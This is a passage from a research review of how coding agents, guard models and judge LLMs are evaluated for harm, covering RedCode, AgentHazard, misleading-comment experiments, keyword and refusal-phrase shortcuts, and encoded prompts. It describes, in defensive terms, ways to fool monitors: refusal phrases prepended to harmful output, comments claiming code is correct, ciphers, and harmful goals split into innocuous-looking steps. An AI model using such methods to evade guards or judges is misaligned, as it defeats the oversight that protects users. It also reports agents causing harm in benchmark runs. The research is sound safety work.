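| Python code with a persuasive preface | 33.6% | 64.5% | 1.9% |
| Short prose summary | 10.0% | 69.1% | 20.9% |
| Step-by-step prose | 5.3% | 88.4% | 6.3% |

GPT-4 also refused requests more often when they were written as code, which suggests that code does not always conceal danger. Guo and colleagues suggest that a prose request looks less risky because the agent still has to turn it into a program, and that agents then fail to recognise the risk in the code they write. Adding safety instructions to GPT-3.5's prompt also helped more with code. The most detailed instructions raised its refusal rate from 19% to 36% for code and from 5% to 11% for step-by-step prose.

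A lower refusal rate sometimes came with less harm. GPT-3.5 refused requests written as short summaries about half as often as requests written as code, but it also did less harm with the summaries because it failed at about a fifth of the tasks.

The refusals may not show that the agent understood the programs, either. RedCode contains no harmless programs, so an agent that tended to refuse any code from a stranger would also get a high refusal rate. The persuasive preface, which urged the agent to run the code as a learning exercise, raised refusals from 19% to 34% for the same programs, so at least some refusals were reactions to the wording around the code. The tasks also differed, because the code prompts asked the agent to execute a program, while the prose prompts asked it to create and execute one. An agent might answer the code prompts by apologising that it can't run code, but still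 start writing a program when given the prose prompts.

A smaller experiment shows how much surface features matter. In one scenario, the fake websites had addresses containing words such as "dangerous" or "abusive", and one agent refused 23% of the requests to collect their contents. When the researchers replaced those words with random characters and left the pages unchanged, it refused 0.8%, so most of its refusals had depended on words that no real criminal would supply. The harm rate rose by less, from 52.5% to 59.2%, because more runs failed for other reasons.

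RedCode's second part, unlike its first, suggests that models refuse harmful requests less often in code than in prose. It has 160 unfinished Python functions, each with a description of malware for the model to complete. GPT-4 refused only 13.8% of them and GPT-4o 19.4%, although, according to Guo and colleagues, most of the models they tested had rejected prose requests for malware in earlier benchmarks. They suspect that safety training had covered few requests in this form. But they did not test prose versions of the same 160 requests, and some models refused most of the unfinished functions. Claude Opus refused nearly all of them and GPT-3.5 refused 87.5%. The descriptions also state the malicious purpose in plain words, so the models did not have to infer it from code. Together, the two parts suggest that refusal depends heavily on which kinds of request a model was trained on, and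 they give little support to a general rule that code is harder to judge than prose.

### AgentHazard: harm spread over several steps

Some harm is visible only when several requests are read together. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) contains 2,653 tasks in which a harmful goal is split into steps that look like ordinary debugging, testing or maintenance. It also tests four guard models, which received only the text of each task, not what an agent did with it. They classified the first step alone, then the first two steps together, and so on up to the complete task.

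| Guard | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

When four steps were joined, the rates were 35% for Llama Guard 3 and 21% to 23% for the others, all higher than for complete tasks. The four-step rates cover only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, so the difference does not show that the guards got worse when given more steps.

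The guards may have been right to flag few first steps, since these are meant to look legitimate on their own. A guard that flagged many of them would probably flag a lot of real maintenance work too. The rates on complete tasks are more worrying, because all the text is available by then and the best guard still missed 73%. But the test included no harmless tasks, so it doesn't show whether Llama Guard 3, which also flagged the most first steps, was better at recognising harm or just more likely to flag any text.

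The largest Qwen3Guard model has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the three performed almost identically on complete tasks. Feng, Ding and colleagues infer that training data, not model size, limits performance. The results support the point about size, at least within this family and up to 8 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about training data, because the three models probably also share a list of forbidden categories, and none of them had a record of what the agent did. Llama Guard 3 is the same size as the largest Qwen3Guard model but was trained differently, which fits the inference, but its higher detection rate could reflect a lower threshold for flagging. A better test would be to retrain one guard on tasks split into steps, along with harmless workflows of the same kind, and see whether it caught more harm in new tasks without raising more false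 alarms.

AgentHazard also tested agents in isolated environments. Unlike RedCode, it used a judge LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, to decide from the record whether each run was harmful. With the Claude Code framework, the share of runs judged harmful ranged from 20.4% for Qwen2.5-72B to 82.9% for GLM-4.6.

Unlike the guards, the judge was given the harmful goal of each task. The researchers followed one model step by step in three frameworks. After the first step, the judge labelled between 23% and 34% of its runs harmful, while no guard flagged more than about 4% of the requests. The agents may already have been doing damage that the requests did not reveal, or the judge may have labelled innocent early actions harmful because it had been given the goal. Checking the state of the environment would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

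### What later benchmarks changed

RedCode's category of "execution failure" mixes agents that were too weak to do harm with agents that avoided it. Feng, Xiong and colleagues deal with this by giving each of their 212 risky tasks a "capability twin", which involves the same work without the trap. For example, if a failing check should stop the agent from merging some code, the twin has a passing check. An agent's safety score covers only the tasks whose twins it completed in all four attempts:

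harm rate = (eligible tasks with harm in at least one of four runs) / (all eligible tasks)

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, reliably completed 92.0% of the harmless twin tasks but still caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible tasks. Incompetence therefore doesn't explain the harm it caused, or most of the cases where it avoided harm. A failed twin doesn't show whether the agent was unable to do the work or refused a harmless request.

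V³AST-Bench uses scripts rather than a judge LLM to decide whether harm occurred. The scripts inspect files, databases and the behaviour of finished programs. They also read logs of events during the run, because some harm leaves no trace at the end. For example, if an agent sends out a password, the password is still in its original file, but the receiving server's log shows that it arrived.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with a judge LLM. Its 716 tasks are set in software projects, and the danger often depends on context. For example, an agent may be asked to reset a database that turns out to be the one customers are using. A run counts as harmful if a command matches a pattern forbidden for that task, if a recorded change breaks a general safety rule, or if the judge finds harm that the rules missed. The judge can add violations but not cancel them, so harm found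 by either the rules or the judge still counts if the other misses it. The pattern rules still partly judge by text, since a forbidden command may count as harm even if it had no effect. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding those where the agent failed or refused without good reason.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) runs its checks outside the agent's environment, which should protect them if the agent damages its own machine. The benchmark leaves undecided cases out of its rates. This is reasonable if such cases are rare or random, but it could make agents look safer than they are if harmful runs are more likely to leave evidence too disordered to judge.

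### What a run cannot show

A run shows what a program did once, on one machine, at one time. If a program prints a greeting only on 1 March, or only on a computer with a particular name, anyone who runs it on another day or another computer will see nothing, even though a reader could find the condition in the code. Harmful behaviour can also depend on a date or a target, and a clean run is weak evidence that a program has no behaviour of this kind.

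A judge that inspects the environment only after the run can also miss harm. In one case that Setia and colleagues studied, the harm had not yet happened when the judge inspected the environment. In another, the agent had deleted a file, and the judge could not tell whether the file had ever existed. Saving a copy of the environment before the run solves the second problem. Waiting longer helps with the first, but the harm could still be set for a later date.

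A check written in advance may also miss harm that takes an unexpected form. Setia and colleagues gave agents four tasks with a harmful aim but no specified target. The benchmark's fixed check caught one of the four harms, while the judge that could explore the environment caught all of them. The sample is tiny, but the result is easy to explain, because a script that looks for one file in one place will miss it if the agent puts it elsewhere.

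A crash on the first attempt is poor evidence that the finished program would be harmless, because the code may need only a small repair. Guo and colleagues found that agents in RedCode failed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as explaining the code without running it or wrongly deciding that a working web address was invalid. In the malware part of the benchmark, they gave nine models feedback from a compiler and a judge LLM and let them revise their programs up to five times. Every model's completion score rose. DeepSeekCoder's went from 49% to 79%, and only about a third of that gain could have come from its lower refusal rate.

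Testing agents in isolation hides some harm. Researchers cannot responsibly let an agent leak real data or attack real websites, so RedCode uses fake servers. Hu and colleagues simulate network services, and acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about later effects. A simulated server can record that a secret arrived, but not what the owner of a real server would have done with it. A scam address that cannot be reached from inside a container does no damage there, so checking the kind of program that *Scam2Prompt* collected also requires looking up the address.

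Running everything is also slow. The full evaluation in V³AST-Bench took about 4,763 hours of recorded running time for 86,496 runs, with a median of 185 seconds per run. At that pace, the imaginary service with 10,000 exchanges would need roughly 514 hours of machine time, though much of that is work the agent would have to do anyway. Inspecting the result can be expensive too. The environment judge used by Setia and colleagues cost about 51 cents per task with GPT-4.1 and under 4 cents with a DeepSeek model. That much time and money is manageable for a benchmark or a few suspicious cases, but not for every snippet a popular coding assistant writes.

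### Static analysis

Static analysis inspects code without running it. An analyser breaks a program into parts and compares them with rules for known weaknesses. More advanced tools trace how data moves between the parts. Static analysis needs no container or network and can examine a branch that would run only on 1 March, but it cannot check facts outside the program, such as whether sorted.txt already exists.

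Meta's Code Shield applies this method to code that a language model has just written. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the filter covers seven programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. A quick scan passes suspicious code to a second, more thorough one that takes about 300 milliseconds. In some live systems, 10% of queries took longer than that. The detector behind the filter had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

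*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) already reported those two figures, based on 50 model outputs per language that researchers labelled by hand as secure or insecure. The outputs were answers to the benchmark's own test cases, so the figures may not hold for other code. If half of the labelled outputs were insecure, the figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.3%. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 73% if only one program in ten were insecure. The figures also concern accidental weaknesses, such as a badly protected database query, not programs written to do damage.

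Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found very low recall in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They ran two widely used analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on programs written for SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed the benchmark's security tests. These are different tools from Meta's, and many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the text of the code. For instance, a rule that matches suspicious lines can't detect a missing permission check, because there is no line to match.

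Grading code with the same analyser used to improve it is also misleading. Lunghi and colleagues fed analysers' warnings back to three models as they wrote programs for another benchmark, RiskyPy. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. Security improved significantly in only two of them according to an independent judge, which the researchers had checked against human labels.

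Outcome-based tests avoid this by running the program and checking whether an attack on it works. CWEval does this and also tests whether the program does its job. Security results can't be trusted without that functional test. BaxBench, which attacks running web servers, requires each server to accept connections from outside, a setting that Semgrep flags as a risk. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's warning to the models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task. The attacks then failed because nobody could reach the server. A test that counted only successful attacks would have recorded an improvement in security, even though the models had broken the program.

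## Judge LLMs swayed by comments and variable names

Running every program is slow, so developers often have a judge LLM read the code and give a verdict instead. Comments and variable names are surface features, so they shouldn't change a verdict about what a program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do.

### Six changes that leave the function alone

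For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the researchers took 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest and paired each with one correct and one incorrect solution that people had submitted. The incorrect solutions ran but gave wrong answers. They deleted all comments, which left 2,000 clean programs, and then made one of six changes. Each judge received the problem statement and the program, reasoned step by step, and decided whether the program was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on Python.

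| Change to the program | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner as author | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
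| Extra function that never runs | 77.7% | 67.2% |

A comment declaring the code correct lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Python programs by 12.1 points, so the model accepted almost half of them. Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect, lowering accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 points, to 59.8%.

Most changes moved accuracy on correct and incorrect programs in opposite directions. The misleading comments made GPT-4o reject more Java programs of both kinds, so its accuracy on incorrect ones rose by 15.2 points. Balanced accuracy on Java fell only from about 75% to 69%. The comments mainly made the judge less likely to call a program correct, and did less to weaken its ability to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. A harm classifier with the same weakness would still be exploitable, because an attacker who writes the comments can choose which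 way to push the verdict.

The other five judges, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had the same weakness. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 16.5% of the incorrect Python programs, but 41.9% when they were labelled correct in a comment. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Misleading comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

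Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Python programs more favourably when their variables had random names of two or more letters, although these names made the programs harder for people to read. The effect grew as the names got longer. Adding eight functions that never run raised the share of incorrect programs it accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may favour longer code, as they often favour longer prose.

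### Why writing tests first was not a cure

The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases for each Python problem before judging the solution. Misleading comments then lowered accuracy on correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. A comment declaring the code correct still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before, and acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 points. Average accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

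The experiment changed only the prompt, so the judge presumably had to predict the result of each test by reading the code. Consider this line of Python:

`total = sum(range(1, 10))  # correct: adds the numbers 1 to 10`

Python's `range` stops before its second number, so the total is 45, not 55. A judge can write a correct test, with 55 as the expected answer, and still be misled by the comment into predicting that the program will pass. Writing tests does make the judge return to the problem statement, which may explain why false descriptions of the task did less damage. Execution-based grading needs no prediction, because the program returns 45 when run, whatever the comment.

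### Newer judges

All six of these judges are now old. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested three others: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model of unspecified version. The two Qwen models are small, so the results are better evidence about small judges than about the best available. The design also differed. The judge saw two answers to the same programming task and picked the better one. The code stayed the same throughout, but a note in the prompt made an irrelevant claim about the first answer, such as that its tone was confident.

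On code-writing tasks, the note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy from 61.0% to 92.6% when the first answer was right and lowered it from 44.3% to 8.4% when the first answer was wrong. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was about 53% without the note and 51% with it, both close to chance. Qwen3-4B averaged about 71.5% with or without the note, although the note shifted its choices towards the first answer. Qwen3-4B also failed to return a usable verdict on more than half of the items.

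To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT judge only with the correct answer first, so notes that raised its accuracy may have simply pushed it towards the first answer. But irrelevant notes sometimes lowered its accuracy too. When picking the correct unit test, the judge was 77.5% accurate without a note, 62.5% accurate when a note attributed the correct answer to a well-known model, and 61.0% accurate when a note mentioned that answer's rich formatting and trivia.

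Stronger models still make many mistakes as code reviewers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and up to 36% under longer prompts. It accepted few faulty programs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a November study of the Claude 5.5 models, describes the evidence on code judges as mixed. Models that reason before answering do better, but repeated runs can disagree and the wording of the prompt can still change a verdict. The study gives its reviewers tools to run tests, which addresses the weakness in the Gemini trial, but it doesn't repeat the six changes, so their effect on current frontier models remains unclear.

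### From correctness to harm

These experiments show that judges use surface features when deciding whether a program solves a problem. They didn't test verdicts about danger, where the effect may be larger or smaller. GPT-4o misjudged more than a third of the incorrect Python programs even when they were unaltered, so many of its verdicts were probably close calls that a small change could reverse. A verdict on a program that openly deletes a user's documents might be much harder to change, while a verdict on a subtle danger might be easier.

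Research on vulnerability detection comes closer, because it concerns whether code contains a weakness an attacker could exploit. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming variables, or reordering or reformatting code, made models perform worse. *SoK* (2025) tested six language models and a smaller specialised one, and found that renaming was effective against all of them. A model's accuracy on unaltered code also poorly predicted how well it handled the changes. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored the reasoning behind the verdicts and found that function-preserving changes lowered those scores by 26.7% on average, or 14.5% when the prompt gave guidance about the type of weakness. *Digital Camouflage* (2025) reports that compiler-level changes also hurt detection by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash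 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Text outside the code can also sway a model's verdict. Commercial review tools routinely give the model the contributor's titles and descriptions along with the code, as *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) notes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments on such context. Shahriar and colleagues found that all eight models they tested were susceptible to cues such as who wrote the code or what an earlier analysis had concluded. The cues mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, not how well it separated vulnerable code from safe code. GPT-4o's correctness verdicts showed the same pattern. Alexopoulos and colleagues used misleading descriptions to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers.

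Thornton, however, found no significant effect of adversarial comments on frontier models, though with only 100 samples the test could have missed a modest one. In another experiment described in *Trusting the Tool*, separating the code from comments that the model could not verify was a partial defence, and it worked better than telling the model to distrust those comments.

A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake, so even these studies do not test whether a classifier recognises malice. RedCode offers a more direct test, in which refusals almost disappeared when alarming words were removed from web addresses, but it covered only one agent and one scenario. (Disease names can similarly affect refusals of requests about biological data.) The missing experiment would change the names and comments in harmful and harmless programs, run the programs to confirm that they still behaved the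 same way, and count how often a harm classifier's verdict flipped in each direction.

### Keyword bias in guard models

Researchers have directly measured flipped harm verdicts in guard models, but in prose rather than code. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) began by examining which words went with which label in WildGuard's training data. Safe examples tended to be questions and harmful ones commands, so a guard could label many of them correctly by learning each group's typical vocabulary, without identifying what was being requested.

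To test this, they gave WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, meaningless lists of words that were common in harmful examples. Both generally flagged longer lists more often. The researchers also changed the keywords around 683 harmful requests without changing the requests themselves. Both guards then missed more of the requests, though to different degrees. WildGuard missed 20, compared with about 5 expected from its normal recall, and NemoGuard missed 135, compared with about 40.

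WildGuard also did much worse on safe prompts with unfamiliar vocabulary. Its precision was 98.4% on XSTest, where the safe prompts resemble its training examples. It was only 39.9% on ORBench, where the safe prompts contain about twice as many words from the harmful list as from the safe list. Vocabulary may not explain the whole gap, since precision also depends on how many items in a test are harmful.

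Tasawong and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of keywords. Shuffling the words of a prompt destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so the guard's score for the shuffled version is an estimate of what the keywords contribute on their own:

adjusted score = f(x) − α · λ · f(shuffled x)

Here f(x) is the guard's score for prompt x, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt. Correcting for the harmful keywords at full strength raised WildGuard's average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for the safe keywords had the opposite effect. Some of WildGuard's right answers had evidently depended on keywords, so the correction removed them along with the mistakes.

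A similar shortcut affects guards that check a model's responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard's training data contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, and that every refusal was labelled harmless. Each label may be right, but a guard trained on them can learn to treat any response with signs of refusal as safe, even if it also contains harmful content.

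Adding a short refusal phrase to the start of a harmful response can make WildGuard judge it harmless, even though the harmful content is unchanged. At least one of three such phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful responses. WildGuard caught only 67.4% of these responses without the phrases, so the phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict for only 0.7%. For two guards trained on more varied safe responses, the refusal phrases changed the verdict for 5.6% and 4.9%, close to the rates for unrelated sentences. This is consistent with the training data causing the problem, although the guards also differ in other ways.

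Feng, Zang and colleagues also identified a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut and suppressed them. Across seven guards, this cut the average rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of normal performance. The tests did not cover code, but comments in code are prose, so the same shortcuts could plausibly affect a guard that reads a program.

### Panels of models as labellers

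Judge LLMs also produce labels that other researchers use as the correct answers. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, used a panel of five models to sort 3,133 prompts into requests for executable code and requests for security knowledge. The second release, *Code as a Weapon*, used more prompts and a new panel. Each judge received the same instructions and eight worked examples, and answered either CODE or KNOWLEDGE. Each prompt got the label that at least three of the five judges chose.

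In the second release, this rule labelled 4,748 prompts CODE and 1,923 KNOWLEDGE, leaving four unsettled. In those four, one judge gave no answer and the others split evenly. All five judges agreed on 76.9% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 95.0%. One contested prompt was a request to "develop" a method for obscuring how a program works. Three judges classified it as asking for an explanation and two as asking for code.

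One judge's answers to 123 prompts are missing because the service that provided it refused them, apparently due to its own content filter. Of these prompts, 115 came from a general collection of 520 harmful requests, most of which ask for information or text. Only one came from RMCBench, a set of 473 direct requests for malicious code, and none came from the 1,995 prompts in ASTRA, which disguise such requests as professional security work. The filter's rules are not public, so malware may have been outside its scope.

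### High agreement, low kappa

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading. If 98% of all labels are CODE, two judges who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree about 96% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judges that agree on a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Pₑ is the agreement expected if judges assigned labels at random, with each label as frequent as it is overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

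Five judges form ten pairs. All ten pairs match if the judges agree, but only six match if they split four to one. Suppose the judges label ten prompts, all choosing CODE for nine and splitting four to one for CODE on the tenth. P is (9 × 1 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96. Since 49 of the 50 votes are for CODE, Pₑ is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02. The table compares this with a more balanced set of ten prompts and with the 160 RedCode prompts in the prompt bank.

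| Votes | P | Share of votes for CODE | Pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 unanimous CODE, 1 split 4–1 for CODE | 0.96 | 98% | 0.961 | −0.02 |
| 5 unanimous CODE, 4 unanimous KNOWLEDGE, 1 split 4–1 for CODE | 0.96 | 58% | 0.513 | 0.92 |
| RedCode: 100 unanimous CODE, 60 split 4–1 for CODE | 0.85 | 92.5% | 0.861 | −0.08 |

The low kappa on the first invented set means that the set cannot show whether the judges can tell the two kinds of request apart. Judges who read every prompt carefully would vote much the same way on it as judges who answer CODE to almost anything. The judges agree equally often in both invented sets, so the low kappa is not evidence that they did worse on the first.

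Four of the eight collections in the bank are more than 99% CODE, and all four have a kappa slightly below zero. Young and Moody recommend also reporting raw agreement for such collections. This is sensible as description, but unlike kappa, raw agreement doesn't correct for chance, so it can't replace the missing evidence. Over the whole second release, which contains plenty of both labels, kappa was 0.767, which is "substantial" agreement by a common convention.

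### What agreement among models proves

Majority labelling works well when judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five are wrong about the same fifth of the prompts, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Shared errors also raise kappa, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. In this example the judges always agree, so kappa is 1.

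Agreement between repeated runs of the same judge can also be misleading. In *Bias in the Loop*, the GPT judge gave the same answer twice on 81.6% of unit-test items when the note about formatting and trivia was added, up from 69.9%, but its accuracy fell by more than 16 points.

Judges from different companies may well make the same errors. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, comments that misdescribed the task lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B on correct Java programs by 18.5 to 29.7 points. These totals don't measure how often the judges failed on the same programs, but a vote among the four could not be relied on to cancel an error that pushes them all the same way.

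The strongest evidence for the prompt bank's labels is the 94% agreement between its two panels. Young and Moody say the panels had no judge in common, but both published lists include Qwen3-Coder-Next. Both panels also had a model from OpenAI, and the first had GLM-5 while the second had its successor, GLM-5.1. The panels were therefore less independent than Young and Moody claim, but their agreement still makes it unlikely that the labels reflect one model's quirks.

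More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels, either. One judge in the second panel, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, dissented more than the others. Removing it raised kappa from 0.767 to 0.832 but left 179 prompts without a majority. Its dissents may have been errors, or they may have marked prompts that were hard to classify, and we can't tell which from agreement statistics.

Neither release compared its labels with human ones, but the Scam2Prompt requests allow a rough check because human reviewers had already removed those that were not coding tasks. The panel still labelled 406 of the remaining 1,377 (29%) as requests for knowledge, with a kappa of 0.768. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the reviewers and the panel were not answering exactly the same question. Even so, a respectable kappa did not guarantee that the panel would classify requests as people had.

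The labels also describe the kind of output a prompt asks for, not how dangerous that output would be. The CODE set includes the other 971 Scam2Prompt requests, which contain nothing malicious to detect, alongside open requests for malware. Counting every unflagged prompt in the set as a miss would penalise a prompt classifier for passing these 971 requests. Young and Moody plan to compare 100 to 300 of the labels with human judgements. That would test the distinction between code and knowledge, but a test of danger would need separate labels for what the resulting programs do.

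## Encoded text and mathematical wording: did the guard read it?

In the studies of comments and keywords, the guard could at least read the words it was classifying. Encoding can prevent this. An encoding rewrites text using a reversible rule, such as a character substitution or a cipher, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. Most encoding is innocent, such as packing an attachment into an email, but some people encode harmful requests in the hope that a guard will pass them and the chat model behind it will still decode them.

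A guard that labels such a request "safe" either failed to recover its meaning or recovered it and labelled the request "safe" anyway. An ordinary test counts both as a miss. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell the two apart because the remedies differ. Developers can train a guard to give the right verdict on content it already represents, but more training on verdicts helps little if the guard hasn't recovered the meaning.

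### An audit from inside the guard

The study tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Each prompt appeared in plain text and in 19 encodings. Twelve of the encodings were ciphers or character codes, two changed the order of the text, and five were surface encodings, which change how characters are stored or displayed. A short fixed sentence before the encoded text named the encoding.

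To find out what a guard had recovered from encoded text, the researchers trained an activation probe on the guard's hidden states to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using only plain text. They then applied the probe unchanged to encoded versions of the prompts. A probe retrained on encoded prompts could have separated the two groups by differences unrelated to meaning. If the plain-text probe also works on encoded prompts, that is better evidence that the guard represents the same content in both forms.

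The researchers took the verdict from the same pass through the guard. They compared its scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at the point where it writes its answer, so they didn't need a judge LLM. They then sorted each harmful prompt into one of four groups.

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Read and blocked | Read but not blocked |
| Probe finds none | Blocked without reading | Not read |

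If the probe wasn't reliable for an encoding, the researchers recorded that encoding as "unmeasured" and assigned its prompts to none of these groups.

### What the probe was really detecting

Researchers usually check a probe with a permutation test, which shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and counts how often the probe does as well by chance. The probe passed this test on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard.

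Each guard was built from a general-purpose language model, and the researchers asked those base models to write out the original text of the encoded prompts. Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode 12 of the 19 encodings at all, and WildGuard's couldn't decode 14. If the guards can't decode these encodings either, at least 10 of Llama Guard's 17 successes and 7 of WildGuard's 12 were false.

Text length explained many of these results. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the difference remains after encoding. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, picking the harmful one by length alone is right about 65% of the time. (Kale and Vishwanath found a similar flaw in tests of prompt-injection probes.) When the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, so that length could no longer help, just 6 and 7 encodings passed.

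They next used the undecodable encodings as a control. Whatever the probe scores on those presumably doesn't come from decoded content, so a score on any other encoding has to be clearly higher to count:

minimum score = mean + 2 × standard deviation of the scores on undecodable encodings

This left four encodings for each guard. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rule excludes undecodable encodings by design, so their exclusion is not independent evidence that the method works.

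The last problem was that the probe had learned from the plain versions of the same 200 prompts it was later tested on in encoded form. It could therefore recognise individual prompts and reproduce their labels, even if nothing it had learned about harm in general carried over. The researchers refitted the probe on half of the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half. They repeated this with 200 random splits. The highest AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one, fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and Llama Guard lost another encoding.

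| Check added | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Beat the score on undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Test on prompts the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |

The control encodings could not have exposed the memory problem because the guard cannot decode them. A probe can recognise an old prompt only if the guard recovers enough of it.

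Without these checks, the study would have had a dramatic headline. In the first analysis, Llama Guard appeared to read 77 of 100 harmful prompts in one cipher and block none of them. Its base model cannot decode that cipher at all. Errors of this kind tend to end up in the most alarming group, because roughly:

share read but not blocked ≈ share read × (1 − share blocked)

If a faulty probe marks 77% of prompts as read by the guard and the guard blocked none, the full 77% count as read but not blocked. On an encoding where the guard blocked 90% of prompts, the same faulty probe would put only about 8% in that category.

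The researchers also put harmless plain text after the sentence announcing an encoding, to see whether the announcement alone triggered a block. For one surface encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 such prompts, but only 25 of 100 harmful prompts that were actually encoded. Its blocks on that encoding were therefore weak evidence that it had read the content, so the researchers dropped that encoding too. Each guard had three encodings left, including one that only reorders words and served as a comparison.

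### Read but not blocked

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher. In plain text, they blocked about 98 and 99 of the harmful prompts, but also many of the 100 harmless ones (23 and 45). The guards therefore offered almost no protection against enciphered requests, but the probe can't show why.

These results are "unmeasured" rather than "unread" because the probe could miss content that the guard holds. It takes a weighted sum of the hidden state at one position, and the content could be stored in a more complicated form or elsewhere. "Unread" is the more likely explanation, since the base models failed to decode many of the encodings, but that is an inference about the guards.

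The "read but not blocked" result held in every check on only one surface encoding, for about 8 in 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard and 7 in 100 with WildGuard. The figures were 17 and 23 when the probe had already seen the prompts. On the other encodings, the range across the random splits included zero.

WildGuard's 7 is weaker evidence than it looks. A prompt counts as read if its probe score is higher than that of three-quarters of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so about a quarter of harmless prompts would also count. WildGuard blocked 71 of the harmful prompts and passed 29. A quarter of 29 is about 7, so the prompts it passed counted as read about as often as harmless ones would. Llama Guard passed 17, of which about 4 would count as read on the same reasoning, so its 8 is harder to explain this way. The probe may also miss content that the guard did recover, which would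 make the counts too low, so Zhang and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds.

Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present in a guard's hidden states, not that the guard uses it to reach its verdict. To test that, the researchers would need to remove the information and see whether the verdict changes, which they have not yet done.

A guard can also make the opposite mistake and block text simply because it looks encoded. The rate of "blocked without reading" was at most 1 in 100 on the encodings that survived, which suggests that the guards rarely do this. But that measurement used a lenient threshold and a probe that had seen the prompts. With a stricter threshold and unseen prompts, the rate rose to between 7 and 26 in 100, so it's still unclear how often the guards do this.

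Results for one guard may not generalise to another. On another surface encoding, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none, and the probe was unreliable for both. Both guards date from 2024, and all the prompts were in English.

### Decoding the text first

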